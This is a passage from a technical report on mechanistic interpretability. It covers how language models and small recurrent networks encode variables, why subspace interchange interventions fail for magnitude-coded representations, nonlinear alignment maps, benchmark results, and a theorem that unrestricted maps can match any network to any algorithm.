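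Questions whose sums are 9 and 21 distinguish the two methods. Both have the answer September, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from these questions into ordinary sums, the model gave different numbers for the two. They also copied activations from questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, whose sum is 30. The copied activation produced the correct sum in 63% of these cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

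The final token has circles at layer 18, but they follow the decimal system, not the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles only on ordinary sums, then used them to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to steer at ten times the natural strength, which may mean that these features don't fully control the later layers. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. Switching these off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

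These results are compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which replaced the circle at the token for the starting day. A model could read the day or month from that circle, convert it to a number and add in base 10. But the results weaken Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Mistral may still rotate the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

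The shape of a representation isn't enough to identify the algorithm that uses it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curves for character counts mattered for the calculation, but Gurnee and colleagues learned this by tracing what the attention heads did with them. In Llama, the month circle was just as clear, but the model did the addition in a different set of circles.

Similarly, a high IIA doesn't always identify which variable a subspace holds. DAS found a subspace for "the answer month" with a perfect score, but at layer 18 that subspace held a sum. Swapping the sum always changes the month as predicted, so the months task can't distinguish the two variables. Feucht and colleagues could distinguish them only by copying the subspace into a task where 2 and 14 are different answers.

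## Features that share directions and cannot be separated by any subspace

A swap can copy a curved feature by copying the whole subspace that contains it, provided that no other variable lies in that subspace. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that don't meet this condition because they store several tokens along the same directions, distinguished by scale. The first token in a sequence is stored at a large scale, the second at a smaller one, and so on. They call this an onion representation, also known as a magnitude-coded representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer before it can read the next one.

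### The repeat task

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single activation vector after each one. Any information from earlier tokens that the network uses later must be stored in that vector.

In the repeat task, the network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then has to output the same tokens in the same order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 neurons on a million sequences, five times for each size. The two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of new sequences without a mistake, and the others repeated all of them.

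Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. To test this, they used a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. Suppose the target sequence is B, D, A, C. The base input has the correct tokens in the second and fourth positions and random tokens in the others, while the source input has the correct tokens in the first and third. Swapping the source's subspaces for the first and third positions into the base should make the network output the whole target. A trial counts as a success only if every token is right.

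Their second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would be useful because the network receives its own outputs as inputs, so after it outputs D, it could find a stored pair that begins with D and output that pair's second token. Each token in the middle of a sequence belongs to two pairs, so changing that token means swapping two subspaces. In this test, they changed only one token at a time.

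| Neurons | Swap, one subspace per position | Swap, one subspace per pair | Edit that rescales token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 512 and 1,024 neurons learned a separate subspace for each position. Those with 256 neurons stored pairs in separate subspaces, and those with 128 only partly did so. The paper's introduction says the 128-neuron networks have position subspaces, but the IIA of 1% contradicts this. Both linear hypotheses failed almost completely for the two smallest network sizes.

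To check whether DAS works on small vectors, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received blank tokens instead of their own outputs. In these networks, the search for pairs reached 95% with 64 neurons, so it can find subspaces in a vector of that size when they exist.

This control also shows that lack of space, which Csordás and colleagues give as the reason for the magnitude code, can't be the whole reason in 64-neuron networks. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot of directions to distinguish in 64 dimensions, whereas a magnitude code needs only 30 directions. But the 64-neuron networks without feedback repeated every sequence correctly and mostly stored them in linear subspaces, so the feedback must also have made the magnitude code easier to learn or use. With 48 neurons, space may have been too limited, since the networks without feedback didn't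 learn the task well.

### Reading the largest token first

A GRU has a gate for each neuron, a number *z* between 0 and 1, and updates the neuron by

new value = (1 − *z*) × old value + *z* × candidate value,

where the candidate depends on the current token. In the 1,024-neuron network, different groups of neurons closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each group kept a different token. In the 64-neuron network, all the gates closed gradually and together. Suppose the gates are 0.9, 0.25 and 0.08 for three successive tokens. If we ignore the other parts of the update, the first token ends up with a weight of 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.62, the second with 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23, and the third with 0.08.

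To show how a network could decode such a vector, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the token before it. Here is a smaller version with three tokens in a plane: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The sequence B, A, C becomes

*h* = B + 0.4 A + 0.16 C = (−0.18, 0.73).

The decoder takes the dot product of *h* with each token's vector, outputs the token with the highest score, subtracts that token's vector from *h* at its scale, and repeats.

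| Step | Vector | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.18, 0.73) | −0.18 | 0.72 | −0.54 | B | B |
| 2 | (0.32, −0.14) | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.04 | A | 0.4 A |
| 3 | (−0.08, −0.14) | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 | C | 0.16 C |

The largest remaining token always outweighs the later tokens combined, because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … never exceeds 0.67. All 27 three-token sequences fit in the plane, whereas giving each position its own subspace would take six dimensions. All five trained copies of the toy model repeated every sequence correctly.

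Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the 64-neuron networks. A linear probe succeeded 1% of the time, and a small nonlinear network that had to predict all the tokens at once succeeded 4% of the time. A new GRU decoder reached 98% when it received its own outputs as input and 25% when it didn't, because it needs those outputs to determine which token to subtract. A probe designed to subtract one token at a time reached 97%. Nonlinearity alone wasn't enough here, unlike in the Othello network, where a nonlinear probe could read the colours that a linear one missed.

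The scales also shrink quickly. In the toy model, the ninth token is about 0.0007 times the size of the first. The GRUs learned their codes even with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many neurons hold redundant copies. Csordás and colleagues don't know how long a sequence such a code could store.

### Editing one layer of the onion

If the magnitude hypothesis is right, we can replace one token by subtracting its vector and adding another at the same scale. For position *j*, Csordás and colleagues used

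*h*_new = *h* + *s*ⱼ × (*E*(new token) − *E*(old token)), with *s*ⱼ = *g*γʲ + β*j* + *b*.

They learned the token vectors *E* and a separate set of four scaling numbers for each neuron. In the three-token example, changing the second token from A to C means adding 0.4 (C − A). The result is (−0.78, 0.38), which is exactly the vector for B, C, C.

The edit worked 87% of the time with 64 neurons (last column of the first table). When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which kept the scale from shrinking in the learned way, accuracy fell to 21%. Like the test for pairs, the edit changes one token at a time, so the fair comparison is with the 1% for pairs. The test for single positions was harder because it changed about half of the sequence at once.

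The edit also worked more than 90% of the time in the large networks, which do have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that because those networks also close their gates in sequence, a different decay rate for each neuron can approximate the sharp closing. Success with this edit therefore doesn't show that a network uses a magnitude code. The evidence that the small networks use one also includes the failed subspace searches, the probes and the pattern of the gates. But the edit isn't flexible enough to fit every network, because it worked only 41% of the time in the 64-neuron networks without feedback.

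### Why a subspace swap cannot do the same

Consider a code for two tokens,

*h* = *E*(*x*₁) + 0.1 *E*(*x*₂).

We want a swap that moves only the first token from the source to the base. A subspace swap has the form

*h*_new = (*I* − *P*) *h*_base + *P* *h*_source,

where *I* leaves a vector unchanged and *P* projects it onto the subspace. (In DAS, *P* = *RR*ᵀ.) Take two tokens *a* and *b* with different vectors, and let *d* = *E*(*a*) − *E*(*b*).

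1. The base's first token should have no effect on the result, because the swap replaces it. Changing that token from *b* to *a* adds *d* to *h*_base, and so adds *d* − *Pd* to the result. This must be zero, so *Pd* = *d*.
2. The source's second token should have no effect either, because the swap should leave it behind. Changing it from *b* to *a* adds 0.1*d* to *h*_source, and so adds 0.1*Pd* to the result. This must also be zero, so *Pd* = 0.

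Both can hold only if *d* = 0, but *d* is nonzero because the two tokens have different vectors. So no such *P* exists for a subspace of any size. The proof uses only the fact that *P* is linear, so swaps along non-orthogonal directions fail too. It also works if 0.1 is replaced by any other nonzero scale.

An approximate swap doesn't help. If *P* moved a fraction α of *d*, α would have to be above one half for the source's first token to outweigh the base's, and below one half for the base's second token to outweigh the source's.

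This violates the second of the four assumptions behind subspace swaps, that different variables lie in separable subspaces. The vector we want is an ordinary one, which the network produces when given the source's first token followed by the base's second. A weekday circle need not violate any of the four assumptions, because no other variable has to share its plane.

The proof applies to trained GRUs only approximately, because they can scale each neuron differently. Suppose *d* = (1, 1) and the second token is scaled by 0.1 in one neuron and 0.5 in the other. Changing the first token then moves the vector along (1, 1), and changing the second moves it along (0.1, 0.5). These directions differ, so a linear map could separate them, though a rotation could not. Csordás and colleagues searched only over rotations, so their results don't rule out a better linear map for the small networks.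 Such a map would have to fit nine separate subspaces into 64 dimensions, leaving only about seven dimensions in each to distinguish 30 tokens.

Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which it is if the hypothesis requires each feature to have its own subspace. The activation vector is still approximately a sum, with one vector for each combination of token and position. It also fits Zhang and McCoy's proposal that networks multiply a token vector by a position vector, if the position vector has only one entry. But the vectors for one token in different positions are then parallel, so their scale encodes the token's position, whereas scale normally indicates how strongly a feature is present.

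### Do transformers use magnitude codes?

The evidence comes from small GRUs on one artificial task. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code suits only sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order, and say it is unclear whether models trained on more realistic tasks would benefit from it. They suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, because large language models represent many features in a comparatively small residual stream, but they didn't test this.

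Even recurrent networks don't always learn the code. In *Brain-like slot representation for sequence working memory in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained to recall sequences developed two kinds of representation, one of which stored each item in its own low-dimensional subspace, as the large GRUs did.

Transformers have less need for a magnitude code on a task like this, because they keep a separate vector for each token and can attend to earlier ones. When one vector holds several variables, they may still occupy separate subspaces, as Feucht and colleagues found for the starting month and the number of months to add. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists the magnitude code only for GRUs, and nobody seems to have searched for it directly in transformers.

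Layer normalisation in transformers subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the result always lies on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A feature that the network encoded only in the vector's overall length would therefore disappear, so one might expect normalisation to prevent such codes.

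A magnitude code survives normalisation because it depends on relative sizes, and normalisation divides the whole vector by one number. Suppose that *E*(*a*) = (1, −1, 1, −1) and *E*(*b*) = (1, 1, −1, −1). The vector for *a* followed by *b* is *E*(*a*) + 0.1 *E*(*b*) = (1.1, −0.9, 0.9, −1.1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.005. Dividing by 1.005 leaves *a* ten times as large as *b*. If a later layer subtracts *E*(*a*), the remainder is 0.1 *E*(*b*), which has standard deviation 0.1, so the next normalisation brings *b* up to full size.

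Normalisation could thus make the code easier to read. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) reports the same kind of rescaling in trained models, where normalisation divides a token by a smaller number when its entries vary less. Csordás and colleagues also found that their subtracting probe learned much faster with layer normalisation. In a large model, though, other features would add to the standard deviation, so a small remainder would grow less than in this example.

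There is some evidence that vector length carries information in transformers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations (2026)* reports that tokens deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree tend to have longer vectors, but the correlation is 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. This code also differs from one that stacks several features along one direction, because it uses the length of the whole vector.

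Mamba, a newer language model, might seem more likely to use a magnitude code because it updates a running state as a GRU does. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer, and matched 99.98% of the features in their middle layers. This result doesn't show whether Mamba uses a magnitude code, because a sparse autoencoder would miss one. If the same token appeared at scales 1 and 0.1, the autoencoder could describe both with one dictionary vector at a strength of 1.1, and the positions would be lost.

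### Two other proposed exceptions

Sutter and colleagues cite a result about grammar in BERT as strong evidence of nonlinear encoding. In a sentence's dependency tree, each word attaches to the word it modifies or depends on, so in "the cat sat", "the" is two steps from "sat". Hewitt and Manning had trained a linear probe, a matrix *B*, to make the distance between two words' projected vectors match the number of steps between them. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the distance *D* = ‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖ with

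√(2 − 2 exp(−*D*² / 2σ²)).

White and colleagues' new probe has the same number of parameters as the linear one but recovered more of the syntax tree's links in all six languages they tested. The share of correct links rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of the syntax nonlinearly, and noted that their probe's formula resembles the one for attention. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found this kind of probe more effective on BERT.

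For the same *B*, both formulas give the same tree. The new distance rises whenever *D* rises, and the algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly adding the shortest available link, so only the order of the distances matters. The improvement must therefore come from training, which found a better *B* with the new formula. White and colleagues observe that their formula is most sensitive to words that are close together, which may explain why. With ordinary distances, the new *B* would recover the same trees, so a linear projection contains everything the nonlinear probe used, and the improvement doesn't show that the tree lies outside a linear subspace. White and colleagues didn't intervene on BERT, so we don't know whether the model uses this information.

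Lee and colleagues list another exception, "centroid affinity", which Walker and co-authors reported in 2025 for handwritten digits in the vision model DINOv2 and for the word "an" in GPT2-Large. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further. A centroid describes how later layers respond to small changes in an activation vector. For each entry of the vector, we add up how much each later output changes per unit change in that entry. If the outputs are max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂) and max(0, *h*₁ − *h*₂), both are positive at (2, 1) and the centroid is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). The centroid is also (2, 0) at (5, 1), because both outputs are positive there too. At (1, 2), only the first output is positive, so the centroid is (1, 1).

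Walker and colleagues propose that features are directions among these centroids, and that ordinary activations can contain directions that later layers ignore. That is a reason to look at how the network uses a vector, but it doesn't imply that a subspace swap would fail. They even argue that in networks whose neurons are either active or off, two groups of inputs can count as distinct features only if some layer separates them linearly. Their proof relies on the assumption that at least one neuron is active for one group and off for the other, which doesn't follow from the groups having different activation patterns. For example, if one group activates exactly one of two neurons and the other activates both or neither, the patterns differ but no single neuron separates the groups.

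## Alignment maps that go beyond rotations

A subspace swap can't separate the tokens in a magnitude code. It also got at most 10 of 16 pairs right in the small network whose output depended on whether two bits differ. Both networks hold the variable we want to replace, but no set of straight axes isolates it. We can instead describe the activation vector in other coordinates, which may be curved, and swap there.

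### Apply, swap, invert

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that re-expresses a layer's activation vector in new coordinates. A swap then takes three steps:

1. Apply φ to the base vector and the source vector.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of φ(*h*_base) with those of φ(*h*_source).
3. Apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, and let the network continue from the resulting vector.

As a formula, this is

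*h*_new = φ⁻¹((*I* − *D*) φ(*h*_base) + *D* φ(*h*_source)),

where *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate we swap and a 0 for each one we keep. If φ is a rotation, this is DAS, and if φ leaves the vector as it is, we are swapping neurons. The map has to be invertible because later layers can only process vectors in the network's own coordinates. It also means that swapping an input with itself returns exactly the original vector, so the map alone doesn't disturb the network.

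For the two bits, *a* and *b*, we can use φ(*a*, *b*) = (*a*, *a* × *b*). This maps the base (1, 1) to (1, 1) and the source (−1, 1) to (−1, −1). Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1). To convert back, we divide the second coordinate by the first, which gives the correct result, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.

### Families of maps

Sutter and colleagues call a causal model an abstraction of a network relative to a family of allowed maps if some map in the family makes every swap produce the output that the causal model predicts. In practice, researchers swap in only values that some input produces. Whether the definition holds can depend on the family. For example, the two-neuron "and" network from the start of this report represents *p* relative to rotations but not relative to single neurons.

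Choosing a family of alignment maps means assuming something about how the network stores information. If we allow only rotations, a failed swap is evidence only against the variable having its own subspace, orthogonal to those of the other variables.

| Family of maps | Where a swap can find the variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, with chosen neurons | In neurons of its own | The hand-built hierarchical equality network |
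| Rotation | In a subspace at right angles to everything else | *p* and *q* in the "and" network |
| Invertible linear map | In a subspace at any angle to the others | *h* = *p*(1, 0) + *q*(1, 1) |
| Rotation, then a small linear map | As for invertible linear maps | The same |
| Fixed nonlinear coordinates | Wherever the formula puts it | Whether two bits differ |
| Curves fitted to data | Along a curve through average activations | Days of the week |
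| Learned invertible network | In almost any shape | A bent encoding, worked below |

Choosing neurons is a special case of rotation, and rotations are a special case of invertible linear maps, so if no invertible linear map works, no rotation or choice of neurons will.

If a small linear map added after a rotation only rescales or mixes the coordinates that we swap, φ⁻¹ undoes it and the result is the same as before. The map makes a difference if it adds a weighted sum of the *other* coordinates to the swapped ones. In the example *h* = *p*(1, 0) + *q*(1, 1), neuron 1 holds *p* + *q* and neuron 2 holds *q*, so subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives *p*. The base (1, 1) then has coordinates (0, 1), and the source (1, 0) has coordinates (1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which converts back to (2, 1), the vector that an orthogonal swap couldn't produce. Every swap by an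 invertible linear map can be written as a swap by a rotation followed by a map of this second kind, so both families allow the same swaps.

A nonlinear map can be less flexible than a linear one. The formula *a* × *b* has no parameters to learn, whereas choosing a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional layer requires setting 4,095 numbers.

### Radius and angle

Suppose two neurons store one variable as the length of a vector and another as its angle. For example, the angle could encode a day of the week, and the length could encode how confident the network is about it. The base activation is (1, 0), with length 1 and angle 0°. The source activation is (0, 2), with length 2 and angle 90°. If we replace only the base's angle with the source's, the result should have length 1 and angle 90°, which is (0, 1).

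Any linear swap has the form

*h*_new = *A* *h*_base + *B* *h*_source

for some matrices *A* and *B*. If we double the source to (0, 4), its angle is still 90°, so the correct result is still (0, 1). But doubling the source also doubles its contribution, *B* *h*_source. The result can stay the same only if that contribution is zero. The same argument applies to a source in any other direction, so *B* has to be zero and the source can't affect the result at all. It has to, though, because a source of (1, 0) should give (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). No linear swap can therefore work for every pair, whatever the size of the subspace and whether or not its axes are at right angles.

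In polar coordinates, φ(*h*) is the pair (radius, angle). The base is (1, 0°) and the source is (2, 90°). Replacing the base's angle with the source's gives (1, 90°), which converts back to (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1). Doubling the source changes its radius to 4 but not its angle, so the result is the same. Swapping the radius instead gives (2, 0°), which converts back to (2, 0).

Polar coordinates can also keep swapped vectors within the network's usual range. Grant and colleagues consider activation vectors that fill a disc of radius *r*. Copying the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) into (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc because it is *r*√2 from the centre. They prove that copying coordinates will eventually produce vectors outside the original shape, unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The disc is a box in polar coordinates because every radius up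 to *r* can occur with every angle, so swapping radii or angles always gives a vector inside the disc.

The method fails at the origin, which has no angle, and is unstable nearby. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are almost identical but have angles 180° apart, so a little noise in a source near the origin could reverse the result. Angles also can't be averaged like ordinary numbers, because the midpoint of 1° and 359° should be 0° but their arithmetic mean is 180°. The averaging problem doesn't affect a clean swap, but it would affect a method such as Boundless DAS, which mixes base and source coordinates early in training.

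A similar formula works for the magnitude code. If two tokens, each +1 or −1, are stored as *h* = *t*₁ + 0.1*t*₂, we can split *h* into its sign and the remainder. A base of 1.1 becomes (1, 0.1) and a source of −1.1 becomes (−1, −0.1). Replacing the base's sign with the source's gives (−1, 0.1), which adds up to −0.9, the correct code for *t*₁ = −1 and *t*₂ = +1. This map turns one number into two, so it doesn't meet Sutter and colleagues' definition, which requires as many new coordinates as neurons. For real networks we also need to know the scales, so Csordás and colleagues learned one for each position.

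### Coordinates fitted to activations

When nobody knows the right formula, researchers can fit coordinates to recorded activations. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves through average activations, and each point on a curve has a position along it that we could swap. But this position is defined only for points on the curve, so a complete alignment map would also have to record how far each activation lies from the curve, and in which direction.

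Fitting one curve per variable may not be enough when there are several variables. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a test with two numerical parameters, μ and σ, that a language model represents along curves. One curve follows μ with σ fixed at 100, and the other follows σ with μ fixed at 500. Combining the two curves did not accurately predict the average activations for other pairs of values, possibly because the parameters interact nonlinearly. If so, the movement needed to change μ alone depends on σ, which two separate curves cannot capture.

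*From Directions to Regions* (2026) takes a smaller step away from linear maps. It divides activation space into regions and gives each its own local directions, so a variable doesn't have to lie in the same subspace for every input. On a benchmark for finding causal variables, the method outperformed other methods that learn without labels and was often competitive with those that use them.

### Reversible networks

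The most flexible maps are neural networks whose design guarantees that they are invertible. Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks, or RevNets, which Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each layer splits its input into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂)
*y*₂ = *x*₂ + *G*(*y*₁),

where *F* and *G* are small neural networks. To invert the layer, we undo the two steps in reverse order:

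*x*₂ = *y*₂ − *G*(*y*₁)
*x*₁ = *y*₁ − *F*(*x*₂).

For example, let each half be a single number, with *F*(*t*) = *t*² and *G*(*t*) = max(0, *t* − 3). The input (1, 2) gives *y*₁ = 1 + *F*(2) = 5 and *y*₂ = 2 + *G*(5) = 4. To recover the input, we compute *x*₂ = 4 − *G*(5) = 2 and then *x*₁ = 5 − *F*(2) = 1. The layer is invertible even though *F* and *G* are not (for example, *F* gives 4 for both 2 and −2), because we only need to recompute *F* and *G* from numbers we already have and subtract.

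Suppose a network stores two variables as *h* = (*p* − *q*², *q*), and we want to replace the base's *p* with the source's. The base has *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, which gives the vector (−3, 2). The source has *p* = 5 and *q* = 1, which gives (4, 1). Copying neuron 1 from the source gives (4, 2), which represents *p* = 8 instead of 5. A reversible layer with *F*(*t*) = *t*² and *G* = 0 turns the two original vectors into (1, 2) and (5, 1), which are the values of *p* and *q*. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (5, 2), and inverting the layer gives (5 − 4, 2) = (1, 2), the correct vector for *p* = 5 and *q* = 2.

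More layers and larger *F* and *G* allow more complicated shapes, but a reversible network with continuous *F* and *G* still can't reproduce polar coordinates exactly with two neurons. Around a circle centered at the origin, a single continuous coordinate must return to its starting value, so it takes the same value at two different angles. With a spare third neuron, a map could use two coordinates for the direction and one for the radius.

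Sutter and colleagues trained these maps in the same way as DAS and compared them with rotations and with chosen neurons. They tested all three on a three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality with more than 99% accuracy. Choosing neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the causal model with *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ and for one with only *Y*₁. With a ten-layer reversible network as the alignment map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer of the tested network.

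The third layer may still hold *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ in a form that rotations can't isolate, or the map may have computed the variables itself from the remaining information. We can't tell which from the score, because Sutter and colleagues also prove that an unrestricted map can always be made to succeed.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers directly compare several families of maps on language models. For each variable, they submit a map, its inverse and a list of coordinates to swap, and the benchmark measures IIA. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. The only team to submit maps, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered two extensions of DAS. One passed the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that squashes large values, and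 the other passed them through a small neural network.

The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. Three of the variables are facts about a city, and the swap should change one fact without changing the others. The other two are the carry in two-digit addition and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

| What the swap uses | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Position |
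|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Chosen sparse-autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 |
| Chosen neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 |
| Rotation (DAS) | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 |
| Rotation with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | – |
| Rotation with small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 |

Rotations beat chosen neurons on all five variables, except for the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where neurons scored 33% and rotations 31%. The nonlinear extensions gained 8 to 12 points on the facts about cities, 4 points on the position, and none on the carry. The small network did no better than tanh alone on the cities, so most of the improvement didn't need a very flexible map.

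These gains are weak evidence that the model stores facts about cities nonlinearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the small network operates only during training. If so, the final score came from an ordinary subspace swap, and the nonlinear step may have helped gradient descent find a better subspace. Arad and colleagues also call for more controls, because an expressive map could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

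### Programmable Semantic Interventions

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, kept to linear maps, arguing that a successful match with a nonlinear map is weaker evidence. Their method, PSI, learns one fixed subspace and swaps it exactly as DAS does, but it gets its training labels from a different source. DAS needs a causal model that computes the correct output for every swap. PSI instead uses a "semantic program", which consists of a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

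One of their examples is a question about the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the right option, so the list is the four labels in order. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the others. Dividing by the total, 0.85, gives the model's "reading", (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). The source is another question, with the labels K, B, Q and D, for which the model gives the highest probability to the fourth option. Under the rule, the base should take on the source's reading, so after the swap the model should give the highest probability to A, the base's fourth label. Training adjusts the subspace until the model's reading after each swap is close to the source's.

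The target is the model's own answer to the source question, even when it is wrong, so nobody has to supply correct answers and the method can pair base and source questions at random.

Muratore and Mathis tested PSI on MIB, giving it subspaces of the same size as DAS's. Averaged over layers, PSI had the higher IIA for 7 of 12 combinations of model and variable in arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks, and DAS for the other 5. But PSI had more training data and steps than DAS had in the published results. When they trained both methods on one variable with equal data and steps, DAS reached 91.7% and the versions of PSI reached between 89.0% and 92.0%. DAS did better for all six combinations in the task on facts about cities, where the model often spreads its probability over many answers, which makes its reading a poor target.

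PSI's advantage is clearer when the model makes mistakes. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answered about 80% correctly. They then swapped the subspace values between pairs of new questions and checked whether the model gave the base question the same answer it had originally given the source question. In the 111 pairs where that source answer was wrong, this happened 86% of the time with PSI and 72% of the time with a subspace trained on the correct answers. Training on the correct answers tends to find a subspace for what the model should have said. PSI's targets suit interchange interventions better because these interventions are supposed to copy the model's actual state.

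They also took subspaces trained on questions with uppercase labels and tested them with other labels, without retraining. With lowercase labels in both questions, the swap moved the answer to the source's position every time. It worked for 92–96% of pairs with digits in the source only, but for only 45–49% with digits in the base and uppercase letters in the source. The model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so it must use something outside this subspace. DAS showed the same pattern, which means the limit lies in how the model uses the subspace, not in how PSI finds it.

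#### Requesting an answer without a source

An ordinary swap can only copy a value that some source input has. Because a semantic program lists the possible answers in advance, Muratore and Mathis could also train a small linear map, called a controller, that turns a requested reading into a change within the subspace. It starts from the log-odds of each answer against the last one in the list and computes

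change in coordinates = *G* × (requested log-odds − current log-odds),

where *G* is a learned matrix. In the coconut example, the current log-odds of X, C and P against A are (0, 2.6, 0), since log(0.70/0.05) is 2.6. If we request the same confidence in A that the model now has in C, the target is (−2.6, −2.6, −2.6). The controller multiplies the difference, (−2.6, −5.3, −2.6) before rounding, by *G* to get the change. If the request matches what the model already believes, the difference is zero and nothing changes. A cap on the size of the change keeps it within the range of distances between the activations of ordinary prompts.

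On the multiple-choice task, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. The same controller reached 81.7% with a subspace from DAS and 34.2% with a random one, but that comparison favours PSI, because only its subspace was trained together with the controller. When Muratore and Mathis fixed PSI's subspace first and trained the controller afterwards, success fell from 97.5% to about 90%, counting only the four listed answers. Joint training slightly lowered IIA, by 1.9 points. The controller could also produce readings that no source provides, such as an even split between two options. For these requests, the average distance between the requested and actual readings was 0.10, compared with 0.18 for swapping in the closest available source and 0.44 for no intervention.

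The carry was much harder to control. Requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 51% for swaps from a real source and 50% for chance. Writing the program was also harder, because the researcher has to solve each problem to list the two possible answers, the sum with the carry and the sum without it. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that their tasks all have short, explicit lists of answers and that a more abstract variable may not have one.

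## With unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm

With a reversible network as the alignment map, Sutter and colleagues matched the hierarchical equality network to its causal model almost perfectly in every layer. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is an unrestricted alignment map that matches them perfectly, whatever the network does internally. Without evidence that the same kind of map fails on wrong models, the near-perfect match is therefore not strong evidence for the causal model.

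### Five assumptions

The theorem requires that:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. All possible texts are countable, and so are all images of a given size.
2. The network loses no information. Two different inputs never produce the same activation vector at any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each answer the network could give, some activation vector at that layer makes it give that answer.
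4. The algorithm fits into the network in the right order. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, no variable sits in an earlier layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task, giving the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, provided the arithmetic is exact. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their trained equality network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activation vector. This assumption sounds the most demanding because networks often seem to discard irrelevant details, but in the equality network those details remained as very small differences.

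The third assumption can fail in a language model, because the last layer may prevent some words from ever being the most likely prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found this to be rare in practice. The fourth requires only that the network be large enough for the algorithm.

If all five conditions hold, each layer has a map under which every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, including interventions that replace several variables at once, so the IIA is exactly 100%.

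### A lookup table for four inputs

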